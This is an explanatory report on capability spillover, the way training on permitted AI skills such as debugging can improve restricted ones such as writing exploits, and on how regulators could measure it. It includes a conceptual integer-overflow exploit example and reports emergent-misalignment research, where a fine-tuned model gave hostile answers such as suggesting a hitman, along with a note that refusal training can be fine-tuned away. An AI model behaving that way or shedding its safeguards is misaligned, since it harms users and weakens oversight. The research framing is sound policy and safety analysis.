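# How general AI capabilities spill over into restricted skills, and how regulators could identify them

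## Lists of restricted AI skills and the problem of general training

A restricted list is a regulator's or developer's list of skills that AI systems may not have, or may have only under certain conditions. Typical entries are breaking into computer systems, designing biological weapons and carrying out AI research without human help. Developers are free to improve skills that are not on the list, such as translation, tutoring or ordinary programming. Governments and companies already use such lists to decide which AI models need tests and safeguards. Some proposals for international control would forbid most developers to train certain skills at all.

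Restricting AI skills by list depends on developers being able to improve permitted skills without also improving restricted ones, which is doubtful for large AI models. Spillover is the improvement in a restricted skill that comes from training or techniques aimed at permitted skills. If it is large, a developer can comply with the list and still produce a model with the restricted skills.

### How a model gets its skills

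Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text and use billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. At each position, the training software computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave a probability of 0.1. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average error. This procedure does not separate chemistry from cookery or defence from attack, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

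Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand medical questions with good answers. It costs far less than pretraining, and anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can do it.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of example texts. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge grades the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to a good grade more likely. To teach debugging, a developer might give the model a faulty program, run tests on its repair, and assign a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model can find solutions that no human has written down. Developers also use this method on long tasks, where the model runs commands, reads the output and tries again.

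Researchers measure a model's skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking rule. A benchmark score is the share of those tasks that the model solved under one set of conditions, whereas a skill covers all tasks of a kind, including those nobody has thought to test. Suppose a model has a single attempt at each of 100 hacking exercises and solves 20. With ten attempts at each, better instructions and a debugging tool, it might solve 45 without any change to its parameters. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a tester who does it badly will underestimate the model's skill. Scores can also overstate skill if the exercises and their solutions were in the training data.

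Developers also fine-tune their models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses every hacking exercise scores zero on all of them but keeps whatever hacking skill it had, and someone with access to its parameters may be able to fine-tune the refusals away. Developers can therefore comply with limits on what a model does for its users much more easily than with limits on the skills it has.

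### Lists already in use

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and specifies four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. An appendix also lists model capabilities from which such risks may arise, including some very general ones, such as long-range planning, tool use and the ability to learn new tasks.

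AI companies keep their own lists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, which are measured levels of skill that trigger a rule or safeguard. At "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model, and at "Critical" it also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) used the same approach with somewhat different categories.

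| Area | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed | Listed | Under observation, no formal threshold |
| Automated AI research | Named as a source of risk | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation of people | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
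| Loss of human control | Listed | Related research topics only | Exploratory | Not listed |

For models with a listed skill, these documents require more tests, tighter security for the parameters, and limits on who may use the model, but none forbids a skill outright. The entries are also broad areas of harm. "Cyber offence", for example, covers everything from writing a deceptive e-mail to taking over a power station's control system. A developer told that a model may not have the skill at all would need a much more precise description.

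### MacAskill's proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a list that would apply to training itself. His note for Forethought, a research organisation, considers the usual plan for an international AI project, under which all development above some amount of computing power would happen inside the project. He objects that this stops the most helpful AI capabilities along with the most dangerous. He would rather limit the dangerous ones, permit generally beneficial ones such as cancer screening, and subsidise those that help society cope with AI, such as forecasting, policy analysis and brokering agreements.

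He puts AI research and development first among his dangerous capabilities, and includes machine-learning research, engineering and chip design in it. He argues that once AI can fully automate this work, each improvement speeds up the next. Systems that are easy to control could then quickly give way to systems that are not, governments would have little time to respond to many new technologies, and a small lead over rivals could grow into a decisive one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds the risk of theft, since a stolen model with strong research skills could keep improving itself or other systems for whoever took it. The paper treats the arrival of such skills as a natural deadline for having safety, security and governance measures ready.

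MacAskill would therefore give the international project a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a threshold of computation and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He describes two ways to implement this. Companies could need permission for every run above the threshold, which the project would grant to trusted firms that accept oversight and agree not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Alternatively, the law could require no permits but prohibit making a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. He calls the permit scheme more restrictive and the prohibition riskier.

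Spillover affects the two versions differently. A permit requirement based on what a company is *trying* to do misses a company that trains a system heavily on ordinary programming and, as a by-product, makes it good at AI research. The prohibition depends on what the finished system can do, so it would catch that company, but perhaps only after the company had spent a great deal of money on a training run it believed was lawful. Under either version, somebody has to predict from the training plan which skills the system will gain.

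MacAskill thinks enforcement is feasible. Only a handful of firms could afford training runs of this size, so the project could audit capabilities regularly during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. The firms could still make large profits from AI that does no AI research, and the penalties for cheating could include prison. He adds that the law need not specify the prohibited capabilities exactly, just as fraud law does not list every form of fraud. The comparison works well for deliberate evasion but less well for spillover, because fraud generally requires an intention to deceive, whereas a developer may unintentionally improve a model's research skills by training it in mathematics. A reader commenting under the note asks what definition could clearly distinguish AI that does AI research.

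He names two difficulties himself. The list might miss a sufficiently dangerous capability, and third parties might augment a permitted model, for example by fine-tuning, into one with prohibited capabilities. He allows that these problems may turn out to be too hard to solve. Spillover makes the augmentation problem worse. If general training has already given a permitted model most of what a restricted skill requires, an outsider needs to add only the rest, which fine-tuning can do inexpensively.

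Much also depends on how narrow the helpful systems can be. MacAskill hopes for narrow superintelligence in areas such as forecasting, like the programs that play chess and Go. A chess program can train on chess alone, but a system that forecasts wars and elections has to read about the world, weigh evidence and reason over many steps. It is far from clear that anyone could build such a system without much of the general ability that MacAskill wants to limit.

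### The rule in *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, includes a related restriction, this time on released products. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, a forecast of a dangerous race between AI developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the new scenario as saying that people cannot stave off superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, but can slow it down until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's first principle is to buy time. He wants AI research to progress at a regular pace each year, without an "intelligence explosion" in which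 AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, quotes the scenario's one-sentence restriction: "AIs that are released publicly by the Consortium should be bad at AI research." The Consortium is the group of states that join the agreement.

The rule constrains only what the public receives, so a developer could in principle keep a stronger model private. A developer might comply by releasing a model that is weaker at everything, by removing research skill from a strong model, or by blocking research requests while leaving the skill in place. These options have very different effects on users and on anyone who later tries to undo the restriction. The rule also needs a way to measure "bad". AI research consists largely of writing and debugging code, reading papers, running experiments and doing statistics, and the public will want a released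 model to do all of these well for other purposes. Perhaps a model could do them all well and still be a poor AI researcher because it lacks judgement about which experiments are worth running, but somebody would have to test for that.

The review's main complaint is that *Plan A* describes in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing power but gives hardly any procedure for deciding what to prohibit. Its main example is a dispute that the scenario places in 2031. A Chinese company has promising results in continual learning, a technique that would let a model pick up skills on the job from small amounts of data. The technique has large economic value, but it would invalidate safety assessments done before release, because a model could acquire new capabilities afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the dispute goes up to the two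 presidents, who bargain and threaten until both countries ban the technique. A member of the *Plan A* team replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that research transparency with case-by-case decisions would still be a significant improvement on the status quo.

The episode shows how quickly a rule about skills turns into a rule about training methods. Unlike hacking, continual learning does no harm by itself. The appendix to the EU Code lists the ability to learn new tasks as a capability that may give rise to risks, not as one of the four risks. The American side objects to continual learning because of what a model might learn through it.

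### A regulator who restricts exploits

A simpler example for the rest of the argument is a regulator that restricts one skill, exploiting software vulnerabilities, and permits debugging, code review and mathematics. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the flaw.

A program that reads a list of numbers from a file might reserve memory by multiplying the length of the list by 4, because each number needs 4 bytes. It stores the result in 32 bits, which can hold values only up to 4,294,967,295. Anything larger wraps around and starts again from zero. If someone supplies a file with a stated length of 1,073,741,825 entries, the true product is 4,294,967,300, but the stored result is 4, so the program reserves only 4 bytes. As it reads in the list, it writes far past the end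 of that space, over other parts of its own memory.

An engineer who hears that the program crashes on a certain file will trace the crash to the memory write, trace the write to the multiplication, and add a check on the length. A careful code reviewer might notice the missing check before anyone ran the program. The math involved is elementary arithmetic with remainders. An attacker goes through the same steps, then chooses the file's contents so that the overwritten memory makes the program run the attacker's instructions, and gets past the protections in modern operating systems.

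The restricted skill and the permitted ones therefore share many early steps. A developer who trains a model on a million debugging exercises that include no exploits still gives it practice in all of those steps. It is harder to say whether the model also gets better at the attacker's last steps. Those might need knowledge that debugging never supplies, in which case the restriction could work. Or the general habits of forming a guess, running the program and trying again might be enough. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's skill with exploits to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which points to the second possibility. The regulator needs to know whether the permitted training defeats the restriction.

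## What counts as spillover

Spillover is a causal effect, and measuring it takes two models. A developer copies a model and trains one copy on permitted skills, such as debugging. The other copy is the matched control. It gets the same amount of computation but spends it on something else, for instance more general web text of the kind used in pretraining. A tester then gives both copies the same test of the restricted skill. If R is the score on that test, the spillover S is

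S = R(permitted training) − R(matched control)

A simpler comparison, of one model before and after the permitted training, would credit that training with gains that extra training of almost any kind would have brought.

The regulator who restricts exploits could use a set of exploit exercises as the test. In this invented example, the control solves 24% of them, and the copy trained on debugging and code review solves 38%. A third copy spends the same computation on in-domain training, which means practice on exploits themselves, and solves 60%. The spillover is 38 − 24 = 14 percentage points. The spillover ratio divides that by the gain from in-domain training:

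(38 − 24) / (60 − 24) = 14 / 36 ≈ 0.39

A developer who kept to the permitted exercises would still get 39% of the gain available to one who ignored the list. A regulator needs both this ratio and the 14-point gain itself. If safeguards become mandatory at a score of 35%, the 14 points take the model past that threshold whatever the ratio is. The ratio shows how much of the available gain the restriction still prevents.

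The ratio becomes unreliable when in-domain training adds little. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, gives results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Security training raised the success rate of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 9.75% to 51.29%, and that of another, Qwen3.8-27B, from 54.51% to 63.24%. A spillover of 4 points would give a ratio of about 0.10 for the first model and 0.46 for the second. The report also covers models given extra training in ordinary coding, the nearest real counterpart to the invented example. The effect on their capture-the-flag scores ranged from substantial degradation to clear improvement, depending on whether the training material taught the kind of reasoning the exercises require, so the 14 points above are not a typical value.

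*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio, the Transferability Index. It trains models on mathematics, then divides their average relative gain on other benchmarks by their average relative gain on mathematics. One model has an index of 741.5% for other kinds of reasoning, even though it got worse on two of the four benchmarks in that group. The index is so high because the model's score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, which dominates the average, while its average relative gain in mathematics was only about 18%. The index also measures gains against the starting model rather than a matched control.

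Most research calls the effect transfer or, more loosely, generalization, and some papers use "spillover" to mean other things. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to character traits such as cooperativeness. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) uses "capability spillover" for a side effect in which a program that analyses two models' internal states together carries a little of one model's skill into the other.

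### Effective data transferred

A gain measured in percentage points depends on how hard the test is. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) uses a different unit, the amount of in-domain data that other training can replace. The researchers trained models of many sizes on Python code alone, and others on English text first and then on Python. They compared how well the two groups predicted Python code that neither had seen.

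Effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional Python that a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict as well as the model that had read English first. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constants come from the experiments. For English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

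For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters. Pretraining on English therefore replaced several hundred times as much Python as the model was fine-tuned on. The paper's own estimate from its curve is closer to a thousand times. The exponents also imply that making the model ten times as large increases D_T about as much as using a hundred times the fine-tuning data, since either change slightly more than doubles it. If exploits followed the same pattern as Python, the same permitted training would replace more exploit data for a larger model.

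The team also tried training models first on a mixture of half English and half code in other languages, such as C and Java. They estimated, by extrapolating to a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no Python training, that starting with English alone was worth 370 million characters of Python and starting with the mixture was worth 4.1 billion. They call these estimates speculative and say they had expected the code to make more than a tenfold difference. They concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on related languages.

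The team's text collection might already have contained some Python, which would have made transfer look larger than it was. The larger models performed as if they had seen Python amounting to about 0.3% of the text, so the team mixed in that much. If stray Python had explained the whole effect, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. Instead, the effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5, and the team concluded that most of the effect was genuine transfer.

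Transfer can also be negative. When Python data was plentiful, small models trained on English first did worse than models trained on Python from scratch, and more Python did not fix this. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found considerable interference between human languages. They trained models on two languages in equal parts and counted the tokens each needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion. If the second language contributes nothing, the bilingual model needs twice as many, 84 billion, and gets a transfer score of 0. A model that needs 63 billion scores 0.5, and one that needs more than 84 billion has a negative score. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. The penalty from adding languages shrank as models grew.

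A further question is how far permitted training could go if a developer had unlimited amounts of it. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) puts this into a formula for the prediction error L:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of in-domain fine-tuning, and E is the error that no training removes. (The α and β here are not the ones above.) As p grows, the term with A shrinks toward zero and G, the transfer gap, remains. Enough pretraining makes up for having little in-domain data if G is close to zero, but if G is large, the model still needs that data, so restricting it has some effect.

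The Python constants can't be assumed to hold for hacking, because Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target and measured prediction error. A model that predicts exploit code well may still fail to produce a working exploit.

### Effects that resemble spillover

Spillover occurs when improving one skill also improves another that a tester can score separately. Dual use involves a single skill that serves two purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of strong coding ability, which is valuable for legitimate work but which attackers could misuse. Similarly, a model that can explain how a login system works can explain it to an administrator or an attacker. Regulators need rules about users and purposes to address dual use, whereas spillover undermines their rules about training.

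Undeclared in-domain data is easier to confuse with spillover, because it produces the same rise in the score. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) examined models that were supposedly trained only on English but performed surprisingly well in other languages. Less than 1% of the training text was in other languages, but this still came to hundreds of millions of tokens. A model's performance in a language was strongly correlated with the amount of that language in its training data. A "permitted" collection of program code could similarly contain exploits, and part of its effect would then come from in-domain training rather than spillover.

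The stray material can also be practice in a type of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models on a general-knowledge benchmark and a school-mathematics benchmark. At equal pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on the first and 19 on the second. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related material, and the differences vanished. They infer that the newer models had already had more of this practice. Someone who knew only each model's pretraining computation would have mistaken the gap for better general learning.

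Better elicitation also raises a score, but it only brings out skill the model already had. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe several sources of such gains, including more computation at the time of answering and extra software around the model. Both copies in the comparison therefore need the same tools, instructions and number of attempts. If the copy with permitted training uses those tools better, that advantage counts as spillover. Software that a developer builds to help a model with ordinary programming can also help it with exploits. That is spillover from a technique, and the right control is the same model without the software.

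Fine-tuning can spread behaviour as well as skill. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user with marital problems. The original model gave no such answers. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for it. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

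The emergent misalignment experiment has the same form as a spillover test, with narrow training, a control and a change somewhere else. But it measures what the model tends to do, not what it is able to do. GPT-4o could already write a sentence about a hitman before the training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment so that it must be a real change in behaviour and not a loss of capability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that a model can be either dangerous or misaligned without being both.

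A regulator also can't use the size of one effect to estimate the size of the other. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, where it appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is weaker on prompts that the original model represents as more distant from the training prompts. Hunter and colleagues raised 24 traits one at a time and found that other traits moved a median of 0.27 times as far as the target trait. This figure is based on shifts in another model's ratings of behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate spillover into hacking or biology, even though it resembles a spillover ratio.

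A model's behaviour can still distort a test of its skill. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models for cooperation also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. A model that refuses less often would get a higher exploit score even if its skill had not changed, so testers should count refusals separately, as Domingues and colleagues do, or use copies that never had refusal training.

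Finally, economists use "spillover" for the benefits that one company's discoveries bring to others. This happens in AI too. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes how the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, so that more developers can reproduce what only large investors could once afford. This report uses "spillover" for effects between skills within one AI system, not for the spread of a skill to more developers.

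### Hard cases

Whether it counts as spillover when a model finds a flaw in order to fix it depends on how the regulator has worded the list of restricted skills. If the entry is "producing a working exploit", finding flaws is a permitted skill, and the spillover is whatever practice in finding them adds to the exploit score. If the entry is "discovering vulnerabilities", the same practice is in-domain training, even if every exercise ends with a repair. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes close to the second wording, since it measures offensive ability through autonomous vulnerability discovery. Beam's developer kept exploit collections, malware source code and attack techniques out of the training data, and still rates the model's offensive ability as competent but clearly bounded. That rating may reflect spillover, but without a matched control it could equally reflect either ordinary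 training in code review or exploit material that the filter missed.

Subject matter is a poor way to separate spillover from direct training in a restricted skill. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on worked problems helped more when they shared the target problems' method than when they shared their topic, even if the examples came from another branch of mathematics. If the same is true of code, a rule that counts only material about "security" as in-domain will miss exercises that teach the attacker's method under another name. It is better to define the restricted skill by what the model has to produce, such as input that makes a program run the attacker's instructions, and to settle that definition before anyone sees the scores.

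*A model may score higher only because it follows instructions better.* Suppose the control finds working exploits but often submits them in the wrong file format, while the trained copy has learned to read the submission rules. Permitted training has raised the trained copy's score but not its skill. Giving both copies the same practice in the test's format, using harmless exercises, should close the gap when they are tested again. The practice material must not teach the skill itself, which limits what a regulator can borrow from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They used about 600,000 examples for mathematics, enough to teach a model a good deal besides format.

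Gains from instruction-following can also be real, however. An attack may require a model to keep to a long plan and remember what it has already tried. If permitted training improves these abilities, and the advantage remains after the format practice, the model has become a better attacker and the gain is spillover.

Permitted training may improve a restricted skill only after the model gets a little in-domain training. For example, permitted training might leave the exploit score at 24%, the same as the control's. If someone then fine-tuned both copies on 500 exploit exercises, the control might rise to 30% and the other copy to 50%. A test before the fine-tuning would have shown zero spillover, even though the permitted training had made the restricted skill much easier to add. MacAskill named this kind of augmentation by third parties as a risk in his note for Forethought.

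The definition can cover this case if the tester measures the difference after a stated amount f of in-domain training, the same for both copies:

S(f) = R(permitted training, then f) − R(matched control, then f)

S(0) is the original definition, and in this example S(500) is 20 points. Hernandez and colleagues measured an effect of this second kind, because their English-trained models were also trained on some Python before the comparison.

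The choice of f matters a great deal because the head start from general training hardly matters once a model has had enough in-domain practice. In the formula, the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of about 44 when the fine-tuning data grows a hundredfold. A regulator worried about outsiders should therefore set f at an amount of exploit data that an outsider could realistically collect, and also report S(0).

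## Transfer through shared representations

Training tends to build internal parts that several tasks use, known as shared representations. Debugging exercises can therefore change a model's exploit score, which would stay the same if the model kept each skill in its own set of parameters. Shared representations are one of the two main routes by which permitted training can improve a restricted skill, and the other is the reuse of training techniques.

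### Why training reuses internal structure

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for every position in a text, and each layer reads this list and adds to its values. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while neurons work on one position at a time. A "feature" is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something recognizable, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task.

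Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the current examples. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, that shows how the error responds to each change. If g_D is the gradient for a debugging exercise and g_E the gradient for an exploit exercise, a small training step of size η on the debugging exercise changes the exploit error by about

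−η · (g_D · g_E)

The dot product in brackets multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, practice in debugging also lowers the exploit error, and if the sum is negative, debugging practice raises that error.

Suppose a model has three parameters. Both tasks use the first, only debugging uses the second, and only exploits use the third. Let the gradients be g_D = (3, 4, 0) for debugging and g_E = (3, 0, 4) for exploits, with a learning rate η of 0.01. A debugging step lowers the exploit error by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, while a step on the exploit exercise itself would lower it by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The debugging step therefore gives 36% of the reduction from direct exploit training, all of it through the shared parameter.

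Real models end up with many shared parameters, partly because training repeatedly reinforces changes that help with many kinds of text. Changes that help with only one rare kind are reinforced less often, and other examples may undo them. Capacity is also limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, et al., 2025) explains that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often serves several unrelated purposes. Duplicating a computation would take up capacity that the model could use to reduce its error elsewhere.

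In the earlier example of a vulnerability, a number in a file makes a multiplication wrap around, and the program reserves too little memory. A model has to connect the crash to that number to predict the engineer's repair, a reviewer's comment or an attacker's file. Suppose that during training the model forms a feature for unchecked values from outside the program. This feature would reduce prediction error on bug reports, patches and even ordinary code, where a check often follows soon after a program reads a length. The feature could form even if the training text contained no exploits, and a model that later practised exploits would already have it. The attacker's last steps may still need other features.

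This account of data-flow tracking is a conjecture. The evidence for shared representations comes mostly from harmless tasks, and much of it from small models.

### Circuits that serve more than one task

In an early test, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019, on two tasks that look unrelated. In the first, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the second, the model reads a list of three objects with their colours and has to give the colour of one of them.

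To find the circuit for each task, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a different input, and measured how much the model's answer changed. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy. In the names task, "inhibition heads" steer the copying away from the repeated name. These heads are also active in the colours task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, which does not help.

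GPT2-Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The model already had most of what the colours task required, but this was not evident from its low score. An exploit test run before any fine-tuning can miss spillover in the same way. However, the researchers chose these heads after a detailed analysis of both circuits, so their result does not show how much ordinary fine-tuning would be needed to get the same improvement.

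Reuse also has limits. In a third task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to complete it with a later year. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit for this task in a smaller GPT-2 model shared essentially nothing with the one for names.

Later work makes the figure of 25 out of 32 less impressive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Almost any two tasks overlapped heavily in whole components, such as attention heads. With one method, this overlap ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 in Google's Gemma-2 models. For single neurons it was at most 0.19, except for two closely related sets of science questions. Two tasks may therefore use the same attention head but rely on different neurons.

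Low overlap is also hard to interpret. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task had an average overlap of only 0.30 to 0.66 in their connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for a grammatical task from different sets of inputs. The circuits had different connections, but on the other sets of inputs each was 94% to 99% as efficient as a core common to them all.

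Experiments that move a circuit from one task to another are more informative than counts. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) tested attention heads that matter for one kind of relation between words on other kinds. The heads worked better when the relations were more similar, and the largest part of the effect came from heads that served all of the relations. If code behaves similarly, a regulator should expect strong spillover from skills close to exploitation, such as security review, and weaker spillover from programming in general. That remains to be tested, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against presuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

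Shared components can also make a second skill worse. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned three models on one task and tested them on a dissimilar one. The more components the two tasks had in common, the further performance on the second task fell. Freezing the common components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance. The dot product in the formula above was negative, meaning that both tasks used the same parameters but needed different values. Overlap indicates that training on one task is likely to affect the other, but not whether it will help or hurt, so internal features are of limited use as a test for spillover.

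### Features that work across languages and contexts

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model that was then in commercial use. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features. Most features were inactive at any moment, so that a person could often work out what each one responds to. They then traced which features contributed to an answer, and checked the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

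In one experiment, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of the question, but only when the inserted features were set to about six times their normal strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. This agrees with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that larger models gained more from English when they learned Python.

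A feature for addition was active in even more varied contexts. It responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, giving a result that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in simple sums, a table of astronomical measurements, a table of business costs and an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to supply the citation's year, which it could calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first issue. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

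Practice with either astronomical tables or bibliographies could improve a feature that a model uses for both, though a list of restricted skills would be unlikely to group them together. But these examples are selected successes. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does.

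Whether a model shares representations between two kinds of text may depend on some connection between them. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tested whether language models trained on one language and then another would carry over a grammatical rule. They did when the two languages had the same vocabulary, but hardly at all when the languages had no words in common. In one English experiment, keeping only about a thousand common words was enough for the effect to recover late in training. Debugging and exploitation overlap in this way, since both use the same programming languages and many of the same technical terms.

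### A workspace for reasoning, and the question of bottlenecks

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more general form of sharing in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, they used 1,000 texts to calculate which direction of change in the model's internal state makes it more likely, on average, to produce that word immediately or later. They found that the model uses these directions for much more than choosing its next word.

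For example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. With the same method, they also found signs that the model had detected a bug in a piece of code. Of these results, this one is closest to the data-flow example.

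To test whether one representation serves many operations, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. They did the same with other countries and with months, animals and numbers, for a total of 192 trials. The answer changed to fit the new word in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. The replacement worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. A model that learns to represent a program's fault this way could use the same representation to repair the fault or to exploit it.

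Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active of these directions at each position. The model did almost as well as before on simple classification and multiple-choice questions, but its performance on questions that need several unwritten reasoning steps fell to nearly zero when the suppression covered the most layers. It also became much worse at translation, analogies and writing sonnets. So a regulator could not use this method to remove a model's ability to plan attacks without damaging other skills. The model's performance in mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, which suggests that writing can replace some of its internal computation.

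A shared feature is a bottleneck only if the model can't do the restricted task without it. Models often have other routes to the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it worked out "Texas" as an intermediate step, but a direct association between Dallas and Austin was also active. Similarly, a model without a feature for tracking data flow could run the faulty program in a debugger and print the value at each line. Having the feature would still raise the model's exploit score by saving time and preventing mistakes. Removing it might not stop the model from writing exploits, and would probably make the model worse at debugging. Similar damage occurs when developers try to make a model unlearn a skill.

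### Procedures and facts in the training data

Another way to study transfer is to ask which training documents contribute to an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Retraining the model without each document would have been far too expensive, so they used an approximation:

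influence of a document = g_A · (H⁻¹ g_X)

Here g_X is the gradient for the document and g_A is the gradient for the answer. H describes how the slopes change as the parameters move. Without H⁻¹, this is the same dot product as before.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 easy mathematics questions on two-step sums, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question.

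| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
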